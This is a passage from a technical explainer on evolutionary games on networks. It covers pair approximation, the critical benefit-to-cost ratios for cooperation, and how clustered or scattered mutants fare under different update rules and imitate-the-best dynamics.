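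Four kinds of individuals matter near the tip. The last two columns give their accumulated payoffs in the coordination game, where A earns 2 against A and 0 against B, and B earns 1 against A and 3 against B.

| Individual | Accumulated payoff | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant at the tip | (k − 1)E(B,A) + E(B,B) | 5 | 6 |
| Mutant behind the tip | (k − 2)E(B,A) + 2E(B,B) | 7 | 8 |
| Resident next to the tip | (k − 1)E(A,A) + E(A,B) | 4 | 6 |
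| Resident one step further away | kE(A,A) | 6 | 8 |

Under birth-death updating, the boundary moves along the link between the tip and a resident beside it when either individual reproduces and its offspring replaces the other. Each one's offspring lands on the other with probability 1/k, so the individual with the higher payoff has the advantage. Comparing the first and third rows therefore gives the birth-death condition. The mutant has the higher payoff, by 5 to 4, when k = 3, and the two payoffs are equal when k = 4.

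Under death-birth updating, the tip can move in two ways:

1. A resident next to the tip dies. The tip competes for the empty place with k − 1 residents who have no mutant neighbours. If the tip wins, the line grows.
2. The tip dies. The mutant behind it competes with the k − 1 residents who were next to the tip. If a resident wins, the line shrinks.

Without selection these are equally likely. The tip has k − 1 resident neighbours and would take each one's place with probability 1/k, while a resident takes the tip's place with probability (k − 1)/k. Weak selection multiplies the chance of growth by

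1 + w × (k − 1)/k × (payoff of the tip − payoff of a distant resident)

and the chance of shrinking by

1 + w × 1/k × (payoff of a resident next to the tip − payoff of the mutant behind it).

The line tends to shrink if the second factor is larger. Multiplying by k and collecting the residents' payoffs on one side gives

(k − 1) × kE(A,A) + [(k − 1)E(A,A) + E(A,B)] > (k − 1) × [(k − 1)E(B,A) + E(B,B)] + [(k − 2)E(B,A) + 2E(B,B)],

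which simplifies to the death-birth condition. In the coordination game with k = 3, the residents' side is 2 × 6 + 4 = 16 and the mutants' side is 2 × 5 + 7 = 17, so the line grows. The tip is at a slight disadvantage when a resident dies, by 5 to 6, but the mutant behind it has a large advantage when the tip dies, by 7 to 4. With k = 4 the totals are 30 and 26, and the line shrinks.

Under imitation, the individual reconsidering its strategy also competes, so the resident next to the tip joins the first contest and the tip joins the second.

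### The coordination game on sparse networks

When each player has three neighbours, a population of A players is unstable under all three update rules, although A is an ESS in the well-mixed population. With four neighbours, the population is stable under death-birth and imitation updating. Under birth-death updating, four neighbours give a tie, and the population is stable with five or more.

The adjusted table also gives an invasion barrier for each degree. This is the share of the whole population that scattered mutants must exceed, after their neighbourhoods have settled, before selection favours them:

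| Degree | Birth-death | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B invades | B invades | B invades |
| 4 | tie | 10% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 18.8% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Well-mixed | 25% | 25% | 25% |

So even where A remains stable, a sparse network can remove much of its protection. Under birth-death updating, the resident strategy in any coordination game is stable if its well-mixed barrier is above 1/k. A's barrier is 1/4, so there is a tie at k = 4. Under the other two update rules, stability depends on more than the barrier, because those rules give extra weight to what each convention earns among its own followers.

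That extra weight matters when the convention with the higher payoff is also the riskier one. In an example from Ohtsuki and Nowak's 2006 paper, the first convention earns between 1 and 3 against itself and nothing against the second. The second earns 2 against itself and 1 against the first. In a well-mixed population, the second always has the larger basin of attraction, meaning it takes over from more than half of the possible starting shares. Birth-death updating enlarges that basin further. But under death-birth updating with k = 3, the first convention has the larger basin once it earns more than 2.5 against itself.

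A network can also stabilise a strategy that would otherwise fail. Ohtsuki and Nowak give this table:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 |

In a well-mixed population, a rare B player earns 2 while the residents earn 1, so B invades. With k = 3, A is stable under all three rules because a mutant competes with the residents next to it, and they earn 3 from it, more than it earns from them. Each payoff in this table is 3 minus the corresponding payoff in the coordination game. That reverses every inequality, so A is stable at exactly the degrees where it was unstable in the coordination game, which means only at k = 3, with the same tie at k = 4 under birth-death updating.

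A is not a Nash equilibrium in this second game, since a player could earn more by switching. It is still stable, because selection on a network depends on a player's payoff relative to its neighbours', and switching would raise the neighbours' payoffs more than the player's own.

### When cooperation is stable

The best-known result of this method concerns the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c to provide each neighbour with b. Under death-birth updating, cooperation is the only stable strategy if b/c > k, and defection is the only one if b/c < k. Under imitation, the threshold is k + 2. Under birth-death updating, defection is always the only stable strategy.

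The tip of a line of cooperators among defectors shows where these thresholds come from. The cooperator at the tip receives b from the one behind it and loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its payoff is b − kc. A defector next to the tip receives b, and defectors further away receive nothing. Under birth-death updating, the cooperator at the tip competes with the defector beside it, which receives the same b but loses nothing, so cooperation cannot win however large b is.

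Under death-birth updating, when a defector next to the tip dies, the tip instead competes with defectors who receive no help, and it has the higher payoff if b − kc > 0. When the tip dies, the cooperator behind it has a payoff of 2b − kc and the competing defectors have b, so the margin is again b − kc. Imitation adds two comparisons between the tip and a defector beside it. The tip loses each by kc, which raises the threshold for b/c from k to k + 2.

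Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, had found the same thresholds for the donation game with a different method. They put a single cooperator at a random position among defectors and calculated when its chance of taking over exceeds the neutral 1/N. The two methods can give different results for other games, as the coordination game below shows.

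With other prisoner's dilemma payoffs, both strategies may be stable, or neither. Ohtsuki and Nowak give examples with k = 3 and death-birth updating. In one, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator gets 0. Each strategy can then invade the other, and the population settles at half cooperators. In another, the same four payoffs are 15, 8, 16 and 0. Both strategies are then stable, and cooperation takes over only if more than 5/7 of the population already cooperates.

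### Simulations and short loops

To check the conditions, Ohtsuki and Nowak simulated populations of 10,000 with w = 0.01. They switched 100 randomly chosen individuals from A to B, ran the update rule for five generations (50,000 updates) and counted the B players. They repeated this 10,000 times for each set of payoffs. An average B count below the initial 100 meant that A was stable.

They varied one payoff at a time to find where the average crossed 100. In one series, A earned 1 against itself, B earned d against itself, and both earned 0 against each other. The theory predicts that A is stable for d below k − 1 under all three rules. In the other, B earned 1 against A, A earned a varying amount against B, and each earned 0 against itself. Here the predictions differ widely between rules. With k = 3, A needs to earn more than 2 against B to be stable under birth-death updating, 3 under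 imitation and 5 under death-birth updating.

On random networks with degrees from 3 to 6, the simulations agreed well with the predictions. This is good evidence about the initial direction of selection, which is what the conditions describe. Five generations of weak selection change the number of mutants only slightly, so the runs do not show whether the mutants eventually disappear. But the runs are long enough for neighbourhoods to form, since by the equation for q, scattered mutants at k = 3 have about 85% of their eventual mutant neighbours after two generations.

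On regular lattices, the agreement depended on the length of the shortest loops. It was very good on the lattice with three neighbours per individual, where the shortest loop has six links, and fairly good on the square grid, where it has four. The predictions failed on the lattice with six neighbours, which is made of triangles. Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite tree, which has no loops. Large random networks have few short loops, so they look like trees locally. In a triangle, an individual's two neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and the approximation ignores that they may well have copied each other.

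*Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* (2008) partly fixes this problem by adding a correction for triangles, and finds that they have the same effect as reducing the number of neighbours. The corrected theory matched simulations on random networks rewired to contain more triangles, except when there were very many of them. If the same holds for the coordination game, A is less secure on a network with many triangles than the network's degree suggests.

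Mathematicians have since proved parts of the theory. For lattices in three or more dimensions, Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, also obtained a replicator equation with an adjusted payoff table, but the adjustment depends on how likely nearby individuals are to share an ancestor. On a tree, two neighbours share one with probability 1/(k − 1), the value at which q settles. On the cubic lattice, where k = 6, the probability is a little over one third, compared with one fifth on a tree with the same k. This makes the adjustment for birth-death updating about twice what pair approximation gives. In the coordination game on the cubic lattice, the larger adjustment puts A close to a tie, whereas pair approximation gives it a barrier of 12.5%.

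Durrett's method excludes the square grid because neighbourhoods on it never settle. Without selection, patches of each strategy keep growing, but too slowly to matter much within five generations. The theory's fairly good performance on the square grid may therefore not last in longer runs.

*The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* (Chen, 2020) proves that under death-birth updating, the shares of the strategies follow a replicator equation on many large networks, including some with unequal degrees. The proof requires selection to be weak but much stronger than 1/N. On large random networks of equal degree, the result gives the b/c > k rule for the donation game. For other payoffs, it does not reproduce Ohtsuki and Nowak's explicit formulas, so the support for those formulas still comes from pair approximation and simulations. The result also does not settle their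 conjecture that the average degree can replace k when degrees are unequal.

Weak selection is also a restriction. In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a 100 × 100 grid under death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population behaved much as it would by chance, and one strategy soon took over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted in shifting patches. A stability condition derived for selection as weak as 0.01 may therefore be unreliable at 0.1.

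### Finite populations and two kinds of mutant

Dubey and Chakraborty extended the finite-population ESS to networks with two types of mutant at once, using pair approximation under weak selection and birth-death updating. The resident strategy must resist both invasion and replacement by each type.

They split their ten mutants nine to one between the two types, and varied the population from 11 to 200 and the degree from 3 up to everyone being linked to everyone. Besides the critical degree in the three-strategy coordination game, they found critical degrees in two other games:

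- In rock-scissors-paper, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, so none is an ESS in a well-mixed population. Dubey and Chakraborty gave paper the highest payoff against itself, and it became stable at low degrees.
- In hawk-dove-bourgeois, a bourgeois individual fights like a hawk for a resource it owns and retreats like a dove when it is the intruder. This is an ESS in a well-mixed population if fights cost more than the resource is worth, but it loses its stability below a critical degree.

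The results for the smallest populations deserve caution. In a population of 11, ten mutants leave a single resident, so the mutants are hardly rare. Pair approximation is also least reliable there, because it requires a population much larger than the degree. At the upper end of the range, the mutants are 5% of 200 individuals, which is closer to an ordinary test of invasion.

Their formulas for a single type of mutant give different thresholds for the finite criterion and the earlier one. In a large population with weak enough selection, a convention resists replacement under birth-death updating only if its well-mixed barrier is above (k + 1)/(3k), which is 44% at k = 3 and falls towards the familiar one third as the degree grows. A barrier above 1/k is enough for scattered mutants to decline when rare. A has a barrier of 25%, so it passes the second test from k = 5 but fails the first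 at every degree. The tests differ because mutants that take over must pass through every share of the population, including the large shares at which B has the advantage.

The condition on fitness can also mislead on a network, because it compares the average mutant with the average resident. With k = 4 in a large population, the average B player earns about 1.67 per neighbour and the average A player earns 2, so A meets the condition. Yet birth-death selection leaves the number of B players unchanged, because the A players next to them earn only 1.5.

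### Clusters that form by themselves

Both methods start from a share or number of mutants, and clusters arise only because mutants leave copies of themselves on neighboring nodes. Under weak selection, clusters form in the same way whatever the game, as *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* points out. The payoffs determine whether clusters help the mutants, but have almost no influence on what the clusters look like.

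Even if we deliberately place mutants in a group, the equations soon remove the effect of that placement. In the 3×3 block of B players on the square grid, two thirds of the mutants' neighbours are also mutants. If we seed a population with many such blocks and set q = 2/3 at the start, the equation for k = 4 lowers q to about 0.41 within two generations, and q then continues towards its usual value of 1/3. By the time weak selection has had any noticeable effect, the theory treats these mutants just like ones that began far apart. It therefore predicts that A is stable at k = 4 under death-birth updating, although every mutant in the block initially earns more than every resident it touches.

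The same limit applies when Dubey and Chakraborty interpret their result as a cluster overturning a convention. Distinguishing a cluster of mutants from a scattered group requires a calculation that uses the mutants' positions, such as the exact formula Chen and colleagues derived for death-birth updating.

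## Testing a group placed at known positions

Chen and colleagues derived their formula for the donation game on regular networks, where everyone has the same degree k. It applies to any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors, and assumes weak selection, death-birth updating and payoffs summed over neighbours. Without selection, n cooperators among N individuals take over with probability n/N. The formula gives the critical ratio, the value of b/c above which weak selection raises that probability.

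### The formula and a ring of ten

For each individual x, the formula uses these shares:

- f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the shares of cooperators and defectors among x's neighbours.
- f₁₀(x) is the share of two-step paths from x that go first to a cooperator and then to a defector. There are k² such paths, including those that return to x.

Let F₁, F₀ and F₁₀ be the averages of these shares over the whole population, and let G be the average of the product f₁(x)f₀(x). Only individuals with neighbours of both types contribute to G. On a regular network, F₁ is simply n/N. The critical ratio is

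(b/c)* = k(N·F₁·F₀ − F₁₀) / (N·F₁·F₀ − k·F₁₀ − k·G).

If the denominator is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough.

Take a ring of ten individuals, so that k = 2, with one cooperator. Then N·F₁·F₀ = 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Four of the 40 two-step paths go to the cooperator and then to a defector, so F₁₀ = 0.1. The two individuals beside the cooperator each have one neighbour of each type, which makes their product 1/4, so G = 0.05. The critical ratio is

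2(0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 1.6/0.6 ≈ 2.67.

Now put a second cooperator next to the first. N·F₁·F₀ rises to 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Only two links still join a cooperator to a defector, so F₁₀ stays at 0.1. Four individuals now have one neighbour of each type, so G = 0.1, and the ratio is

2(1.6 − 0.1) / (1.6 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 3/1.2 = 2.5.

Other arrangements need only the same two counts:

| Cooperators on the ring of ten | Links between cooperators and defectors | Individuals with one neighbour of each type | Critical ratio |
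|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Two, adjacent | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Two, with one defector between them | 4 | 2 | 2.55 |
| Two, at least three steps apart | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Three, each at least three steps apart | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| A block of five | 2 | 4 | 2.29 |

For a fixed number of cooperators, the ratio falls when fewer links join the two types and when fewer individuals have neighbours of both types. A block of five has the same boundary as an adjacent pair, but its ratio is lower because N·F₁·F₀ is largest when half the population cooperates.

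The formula reflects who competes with whom. When an individual dies, its neighbours compete for the empty place, so a cooperator beside that place competes with individuals two steps away. The cooperator gets help from its own neighbours, one step away, while its competitors get help from theirs, which are up to three steps from the cooperator. Cooperation therefore gains if cooperators are more common one step from a cooperator than three steps away, by enough to cover the cost of helping.

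These differences change as the population evolves, but under weak selection they change almost as they would if the game had no effect. Chen and colleagues traced ancestry backwards in that neutral process and added up the differences over time, from the starting arrangement until one type took over. The total depends only on the averages at the start.

### When more cooperators make things worse

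On the ring, a second cooperator lowers the critical ratio if it is next to the first and raises it if it is at least three steps away. A third cooperator, also distant, raises the ratio again, to 3. If n cooperators take random positions, the ratio is k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), the same as for one cooperator. Placing a second cooperator beside the first always lowers the ratio when N > 2k, and lowers it more if the two share neighbours.

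The number and arrangement of initial cooperators may determine whether selection can favour cooperation at all. Chen and colleagues describe a network of nine individuals, each with four neighbours, where selection favours a single cooperator only if b/c exceeds 28. If the same network starts with more cooperators in a certain arrangement, no benefit is large enough. On a network of eight individuals with four neighbours each, selection never favours a single cooperator but can favour some groups of two to six.

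The Frucht graph has 12 individuals with three neighbours each and no symmetries, so no two positions are equivalent. Selection favours a single cooperator only if b/c exceeds 5, wherever it starts. The worst arrangement has three cooperators at least three steps apart, which raises the critical ratio to 6. The best is a tight group of five with only three links to the defectors outside, which lowers it to about 3.64. Adding more cooperators to that group raises the ratio again. If b/c is 4, selection therefore favours the group of five but opposes a lone cooperator.

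The work needed to evaluate an arrangement grows in proportion to k²N, but finding the best one is harder because there are 2ᴺ arrangements. Chen and colleagues left open whether a fast method can find it. In *Seed Selection in the Heterogeneous Moran Process*, Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2024) studied the related problem of choosing a fixed number of starting mutants to maximise their chance of taking over when the environment varies across the network. They proved that even telling whether the best possible chance is 0 or 1 is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. In a restricted version, repeatedly adding the mutant that helps most guarantees at least 63% of the best possible chance. These results are for mutants whose fitness doesn't depend on a game, so they don't settle the question for cooperators on regular networks.

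### Defectors and other games

The critical ratio stays the same if every cooperator becomes a defector and vice versa. The formula therefore also tests whether a population of cooperators can withstand a group of defectors. If b/c is above the critical ratio for an arrangement, defectors starting in those positions have less than their neutral chance of taking over.

On the ring of ten with b/c = 2.6, selection favours two adjacent cooperators among resident defectors, but not two distant ones. Among resident cooperators, selection favours two distant defectors but not two adjacent ones. A resident strategy can therefore resist a connected group of mutants but not the same number of scattered ones, so a test of cooperation against defectors should include both connected and scattered defectors.

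For other two-strategy games, Chen and colleagues compare the chance that one strategy takes over from a given arrangement with the chance that the other does when the two swap places. In the coordination game, strategy B is favoured in this sense if

σE(B,B) + E(B,A) > σE(A,A) + E(A,B),

where σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1). With the payoffs used here, this becomes 3σ + 1 > 2σ, or σ > −1, which is true for every arrangement on every regular network of more than two individuals. The comparison therefore always favours the better convention, but it doesn't establish that a particular group of B players has more than its neutral chance.

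On the ring, we can use the length of the block to calculate its chance of taking over. With ten individuals, death-birth updating and w = 0.01, one B player takes over about 10.6% of the time and an adjacent pair about 21.3%. Both exceed the neutral chances of 10% and 20%.

### Better than chance can still be unlikely

The critical ratio shows only the direction in which selection changes the cooperators' chance. The chance itself is approximately

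n/N + (w/2)[b × denominator − c × numerator],

where the numerator and denominator are those of the critical ratio. On the ring of ten with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, this gives:

| Cooperators at the start | Without selection | With weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10.1% |
| Two, at least three steps apart | 20% | 20.1% |
| Two, adjacent | 20% | 20.3% |
| A block of five | 50% | 50.75% |

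Every arrangement in the table passes the test, yet a lone cooperator still dies out about nine times in ten. In a large population, a small group has only a tiny chance of taking over under neutral drift, so it can pass the test and still almost always die out. A resident strategy may therefore last a long time even when such groups pass the test against it.

A lower critical ratio doesn't always mean a larger increase either. At b/c = 3, one cooperator and two distant ones gain the same 0.1 percentage points. At higher ratios the distant pair gains more, although its critical ratio is higher. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, found the same when comparing two networks of 50 individuals. With b = 10 and c = 1, the network with the higher critical ratio gave a rare cooperator the larger increase. Assessing how vulnerable a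 population is therefore means calculating the chance of takeover as well as the critical ratio.

### Clustering without a game

In the donation game, moving cooperators closer together changes both their payoffs and whom they compete with. Xiao and Wu isolated the second effect by giving mutants a fixed fitness. They found that under death-birth updating, placing mutants next to each other amplifies selection, whether it acts for or against them.

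Xiao and Wu measured how quickly the mutants' chance of taking over changes as their fitness moves away from the residents'. On a ring of size N, the rate per unit of relative fitness is (2N − 5)/(2N) for an adjacent pair and (2N − 6)/(2N) for a separated pair at any distance. These rates are 0.583 and 0.5 for N = 6, and 0.975 and 0.97 for N = 100. Xiao and Wu found this pattern by calculation for rings of 6, 25 and 100 and left the general proof open.

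The pattern follows from the sums in Chen and colleagues' proof. On any regular network, a small fitness advantage s changes the chance of takeover by about

s[n(N − n) − L/k] / (2N),

where L is the number of links between mutants and residents. An adjacent pair on a ring has two such links and a separated pair has four, which gives Xiao and Wu's two expressions. Fewer links between the types mean that a group takes longer on average to win or die out, so selection has longer to act on it.

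The same amplification occurs in the donation game, where it makes the cost more harmful. Moving two distant cooperators together on the ring of ten raises the term multiplied by c from 2.8 to 3, but it also raises the term multiplied by b from 1 to 1.2. The benefit term grows by 20% and the cost term by 7%, so the critical ratio falls. Clustering would hurt a strategy that only bore a cost, but it helps cooperators because they also keep more of the benefits.

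When selection is stronger, the distance between separated mutants also matters. Their chance is lowest with a single resident between them and improves with distance, whether they are advantageous or disadvantageous. Advantageous mutants do best when adjacent. Pair approximation misses some of these differences. On a ring of 25, it gives two mutants the same chance at every distance once at least two residents separate them, because their share of mutant neighbours is the same.

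Separated mutants also take over faster when they succeed. On a ring of six without selection, a successful takeover takes an average of 32 updates when the two mutants start next to each other, 29.5 when one resident separates them, and 28.4 when they start on opposite sides. Xiao and Wu compare this to an infection with several sources, because an adjacent pair can spread to only two residents at first, while a well-separated pair can spread to four. A simulation that stops after a fixed time could therefore make scattered mutants look more successful than they are in the long run.

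### Birth-death updating

No arrangement makes selection favour cooperators on a regular network under birth-death updating. Chen and colleagues showed that their chance of taking over is then approximately

n/N − (wk/2)(b·F₁₀ + c·N·F₁·F₀).

Both terms reduce the chance of takeover, and the benefit term reduces it in proportion to the number of links between cooperators and defectors. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01 on the ring of ten, two adjacent cooperators take over about 18.1% of the time and two distant ones about 17.8%, both below the neutral 20%. Clustering makes the reduction smaller because fewer defectors receive help.

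This result depends on equal contacts. In *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, Chowdhury (2026) considered networks in which some pairs interact, and replace each other's offspring, more often than others. If a network has at least six individuals and a path that visits each of them once, suitable contact weights can favour cooperation under birth-death updating at any b/c above 1. Here "favour" means that one cooperator is more likely to replace a population of defectors than one defector is to replace a population of cooperators.

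The contact weights create protected positions, where an individual often sends offspring to a neighbour that rarely sends any back. The individual's strategy spreads to at least two followers, and together they form a group that usually shares one strategy. Two such groups then compete almost as units. Members of a cooperating group earn about b − c each and members of a defecting group earn about zero, so the cooperating group has the advantage whenever b exceeds c.

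The result requires very unequal contacts when b/c is close to 1, and it depends on where mutants appear. On a path of five individuals, the critical ratio cannot fall below 7 if the mutant's position is random. If mutants arise among newborn offspring instead, no weights on that path favour cooperation, because births seldom replace the protected individual. Even so, Chowdhury's result shows that clustering can sometimes rescue cooperation under birth-death updating.

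### Irregular and changing networks

McAvoy and Allen extended the calculation to any starting arrangement on any connected network, including those with unequal degrees or contact weights. The first change is that n/N is no longer the neutral comparison. An individual's neutral chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population is proportional to its degree under death-birth updating, and to one divided by its degree under birth-death updating.

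In a star of ten individuals, one hub is linked to nine others that have no other neighbours. A mutant at the hub has a neutral chance of taking over of 50% under death-birth updating but only 1.2% under birth-death updating. Comparing either with 1/N = 10% would confuse the effect of the position with the effect of the strategy. A group's chance should be compared with the sum of its members' neutral chances.

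Calculating the effect of selection in the donation game still involves comparing individuals one, two and three steps apart, but there is no longer a simple formula based on local counts. McAvoy and Allen solve a set of linear equations, one for each pair of individuals. For a coordination game, the equations must also cover groups of three, because an individual's payoff depends on the combination of its own strategy and its neighbour's. The number of equations then grows as N³ rather than N², which is still far fewer than the 2ᴺ possible states of the population. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies the method to games whose payoffs can change over time.

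The network itself may also change while strategies spread, and new links can break up a group of cooperators. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, found that these changes are often bad for such a group, but that networks with dense and sparse communities can be an exception. In their main example, half the population forms a star and the other half a fully connected community, with one link between them. From time to time, the two halves swap structures.

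If either structure is permanent and the population has at least 17 members, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation under death-birth updating. If the halves swap structures about once per generation, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds about 7. Cooperators spread in the star faster than they disappear from the dense community, and each swap turns the other half into the star. This advantage disappears when swaps are very rare.

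These calculations start from one cooperator at a random position, so they don't test a chosen group. They show that a group's initial links may not be enough to predict its success if those links change before the contest ends.

### Why position matters less in large networks

Chen and colleagues proved that, for a fixed degree k, the critical ratio approaches k for every arrangement as the population grows, which agrees with the b/c > k rule for scattered mutants. In a population of 10,000 where each individual has four neighbours, their bound puts the ratio within 0.4 of 4 for any arrangement, and the difference is usually much smaller.

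Consider nine cooperators on a square grid whose opposite edges are joined, so that everyone has four neighbours. The formula gives:

| Size of grid | 3×3 block | Nine cooperators at least three steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| 100×100 | 4.001 | 4.002 |

In a large population, the block breaks up long before weak selection has much effect, as it does under pair approximation. The formula is therefore most useful for small networks, where the start makes up more of the contest.

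The conclusion depends on how weak selection is. In the weak-selection limit, payoffs have too little influence to hold the block together or push its boundary outwards. If individuals instead always copy their most successful neighbour, a small block can start growing immediately, however large the grid is.

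## Finding the smallest cluster that can grow

The imitate-the-best rule involves no randomness after the start, so we can work out by hand whether a cluster grows, persists or vanishes.

### Nowak and May's game

Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the standard example in 1992. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b > 1 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Individuals live on a square grid and play with their eight surrounding neighbours, but not with themselves. Then everyone switches at the same moment to the strategy with the highest total payoff among themselves and their neighbours, keeping their current strategy if there is a tie.

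A cooperator's payoff is the number of cooperators among its neighbours, and a defector's payoff is b times that number. In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator would earn x per encounter and a defector would earn bx. Defectors would earn more at any x above 0, so no group of cooperators could invade, however large.

With these payoffs, a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0, the same as a defector would. In a true prisoner's dilemma the cooperator would earn less, so this game is on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove.

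### Cooperators among defectors

Nowak (2006) analyzes the smallest clusters in *Spatial Games*. A lone cooperator earns 0 while the defectors around it earn b, so it switches to defection in the next step.

In a 2×2 block, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defectors along the sides each touch two cooperators and earn 2b, the highest score of any defector. If b < 3/2, the cooperators score higher, all 12 surrounding defectors copy them, and the block becomes a 4×4 square that keeps growing. If b > 3/2, every cooperator has a neighbouring defector with a higher score, and the block vanishes in one step.

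A 3×3 block is stronger because its centre touches no defectors:

| Individual | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the centre | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 3 |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 3b |
| Defector facing a corner from the side | 2 | 2b |
| Defector diagonally outside a corner | 1 | b |

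The defectors along a side compare the 5 earned by the cooperator in the middle of that side with the 3b earned by the best-placed defector, so they join the block if b < 5/3. A defector diagonally outside a corner has only one cooperating neighbor, the corner cooperator, which earns 3. Its best-placed defecting neighbors earn 2b, so it joins only if b < 3/2. When b is between 3/2 and 5/3, the block gains 12 members and becomes a 5×5 square without its corners, which continues to grow.

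When b is above 5/3, the sides stop moving, but the block survives. Although its outer members earn less than the defectors facing them, they all touch the centre, which earns 8, so they keep copying a cooperator. Once 3b exceeds 8 (b > 8/3), the eight outer members defect, and the centre defects one step later.

Between 3/2 and 5/3, the smallest rectangle that can grow is a 2×3 block. Its two middle cooperators earn 5 each, and the defectors along the long sides copy them, turning the block into a 3×4 rectangle. Above 5/3, no rectangle can grow, because a defector beside a straight edge has cooperating neighbors only in the first row, and they earn at most 5 regardless of how many cooperators are behind them.

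Some clusters move instead of growing. Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that travels through a population of defectors when b is between 3/2 and 5/3. A single walker changes little, but a collision between two can start a lasting expansion. Kearns and Suri's proof does not rule out groups that survive by moving, and the walker is an example of one, at least on this grid.

### Defectors among cooperators

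A lone defector in a population of cooperators earns 8b, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours copy it. Each defector in the resulting 3×3 block earns less than the first one did. The centre earns nothing, a defector in the middle of a side earns 3b, and one at a corner earns 5b. Cooperators touching the block earn between 5 and 7, and those just beyond them earn 8. The block can expand only if its corners earn more than these outer cooperators, which requires 5b > 8, or b > 8/5.

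Putting the two directions together gives the following:

| Value of b | Cooperators among defectors | One defector among cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | A 2×2 block grows | Alternates between one defector and nine |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | A 2×2 block grows | Cycles through one, nine and five |
| 7/5 to 3/2 | A 2×2 block grows | Stops at nine |
| 3/2 to 8/5 | 2×3 and 3×3 blocks grow | Stops at nine |
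| 8/5 to 5/3 | 2×3 and 3×3 blocks grow | Keeps spreading |
| 5/3 to 8/3 | A 3×3 block persists | Keeps spreading |

Between 8/5 and 5/3, each strategy can invade the other. Defectors gain ground at the corners of their clusters, where they touch five cooperators, and lose it along straight edges, where they touch three. Clusters keep growing, colliding and breaking up, but from most starting arrangements the share of cooperators settles near 30%. Outside this range, the final share depends strongly on the starting arrangement.

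When b < 8/5, a population of cooperators can therefore limit the spread of a single defector's descendants but never eliminates them. Defection is even less secure. Although it is an ESS in this game, six cooperators in the right place can invade a population of defectors of any size when b < 5/3.

### Fundamental clusters

Christoph Hauert extended this check to all games with two players and two strategies in a 2001 paper on "fundamental clusters", small blocks whose fate indicates what will happen to the whole population. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, then tested the idea in simulations. The calculation starts by rescaling the payoffs so that two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector earns T from a cooperator, who earns S in return. A cooperator in the middle of a side of a 3×3 block then earns 5 + 3S, and the defector facing it earns 3T. The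 side advances if

T < S + 5/3.

With four neighbours, the block to examine is 2×2. Each member earns 2 + 2S and each defector beside it earns T, so the block grows if T < 2 + 2S. Nowak and May's game has S = 0 and T = b, so the thresholds for b are 5/3 with eight neighbours and 2 with four.

Hauert ran simulations over a wide range of S and T, starting with 20% or 80% cooperators at random positions. With 20%, the share of cooperators changed sharply close to these lines. The lines were harder to see with 80%, partly because many blocks that could persist without growing had formed by chance. Hauert recommends using the behavior of a single block as a rule of thumb for the whole system. This works best when cooperators start out rare, as they do in an invasion.

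In the donation game with eight neighbours, the same counting shows that a 3×3 block of cooperators grows if b/c > 4, because a cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5b − 8c and the defector facing it earns 3b. This is half the ratio of 8 that cooperation needs under death-birth updating with weak selection. A block of defectors can expand if 5b > 8b − 8c, or b/c < 8/3. Between 8/3 and 4, neither strategy can expand from a 3×3 block, and a block of either persists among residents of the other type. The range where each strategy can invade the other therefore exists only in games like Nowak and May's, with S above −1/15, so that a cooperator loses almost nothing by being exploited.

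In the coordination game used earlier, a B player with m B neighbours out of eight earns 8 + 2m, and an A player earns 16 − 2m. Take A as the resident strategy:

- A lone B player earns 8, its neighbours earn 14, and it switches back.
- In a 2×2 block, each B player earns 14. No resident touching the block earns more, so the block persists. It cannot recruit, because the residents beside it also see undisturbed A players earning 16.
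- In a 2×3 block, the two B players in the middle earn 18. The residents on the long sides copy them, and the cluster grows without limit.

Five B players are enough if they form a U, because the resident in the gap switches to B and completes the 2×3 block. If everyone copies the best-scoring neighbour, these five can overturn the convention in a population of a million, despite the invasion barrier of 25%.

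Following a cluster for one step isn't always enough to tell whether it will keep growing, because growth depends on the shapes the cluster takes as well as its starting size. On the grid with four neighbours, a 3×3 block of B players first gains four members, one on each side, and then stops. The block has become a diamond, and the B players on its diagonal edges earn an average of 2 or less, while distant residents earn 2. A resident beside the diamond therefore has no higher-scoring B player to copy.

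### How often the right cluster forms by chance

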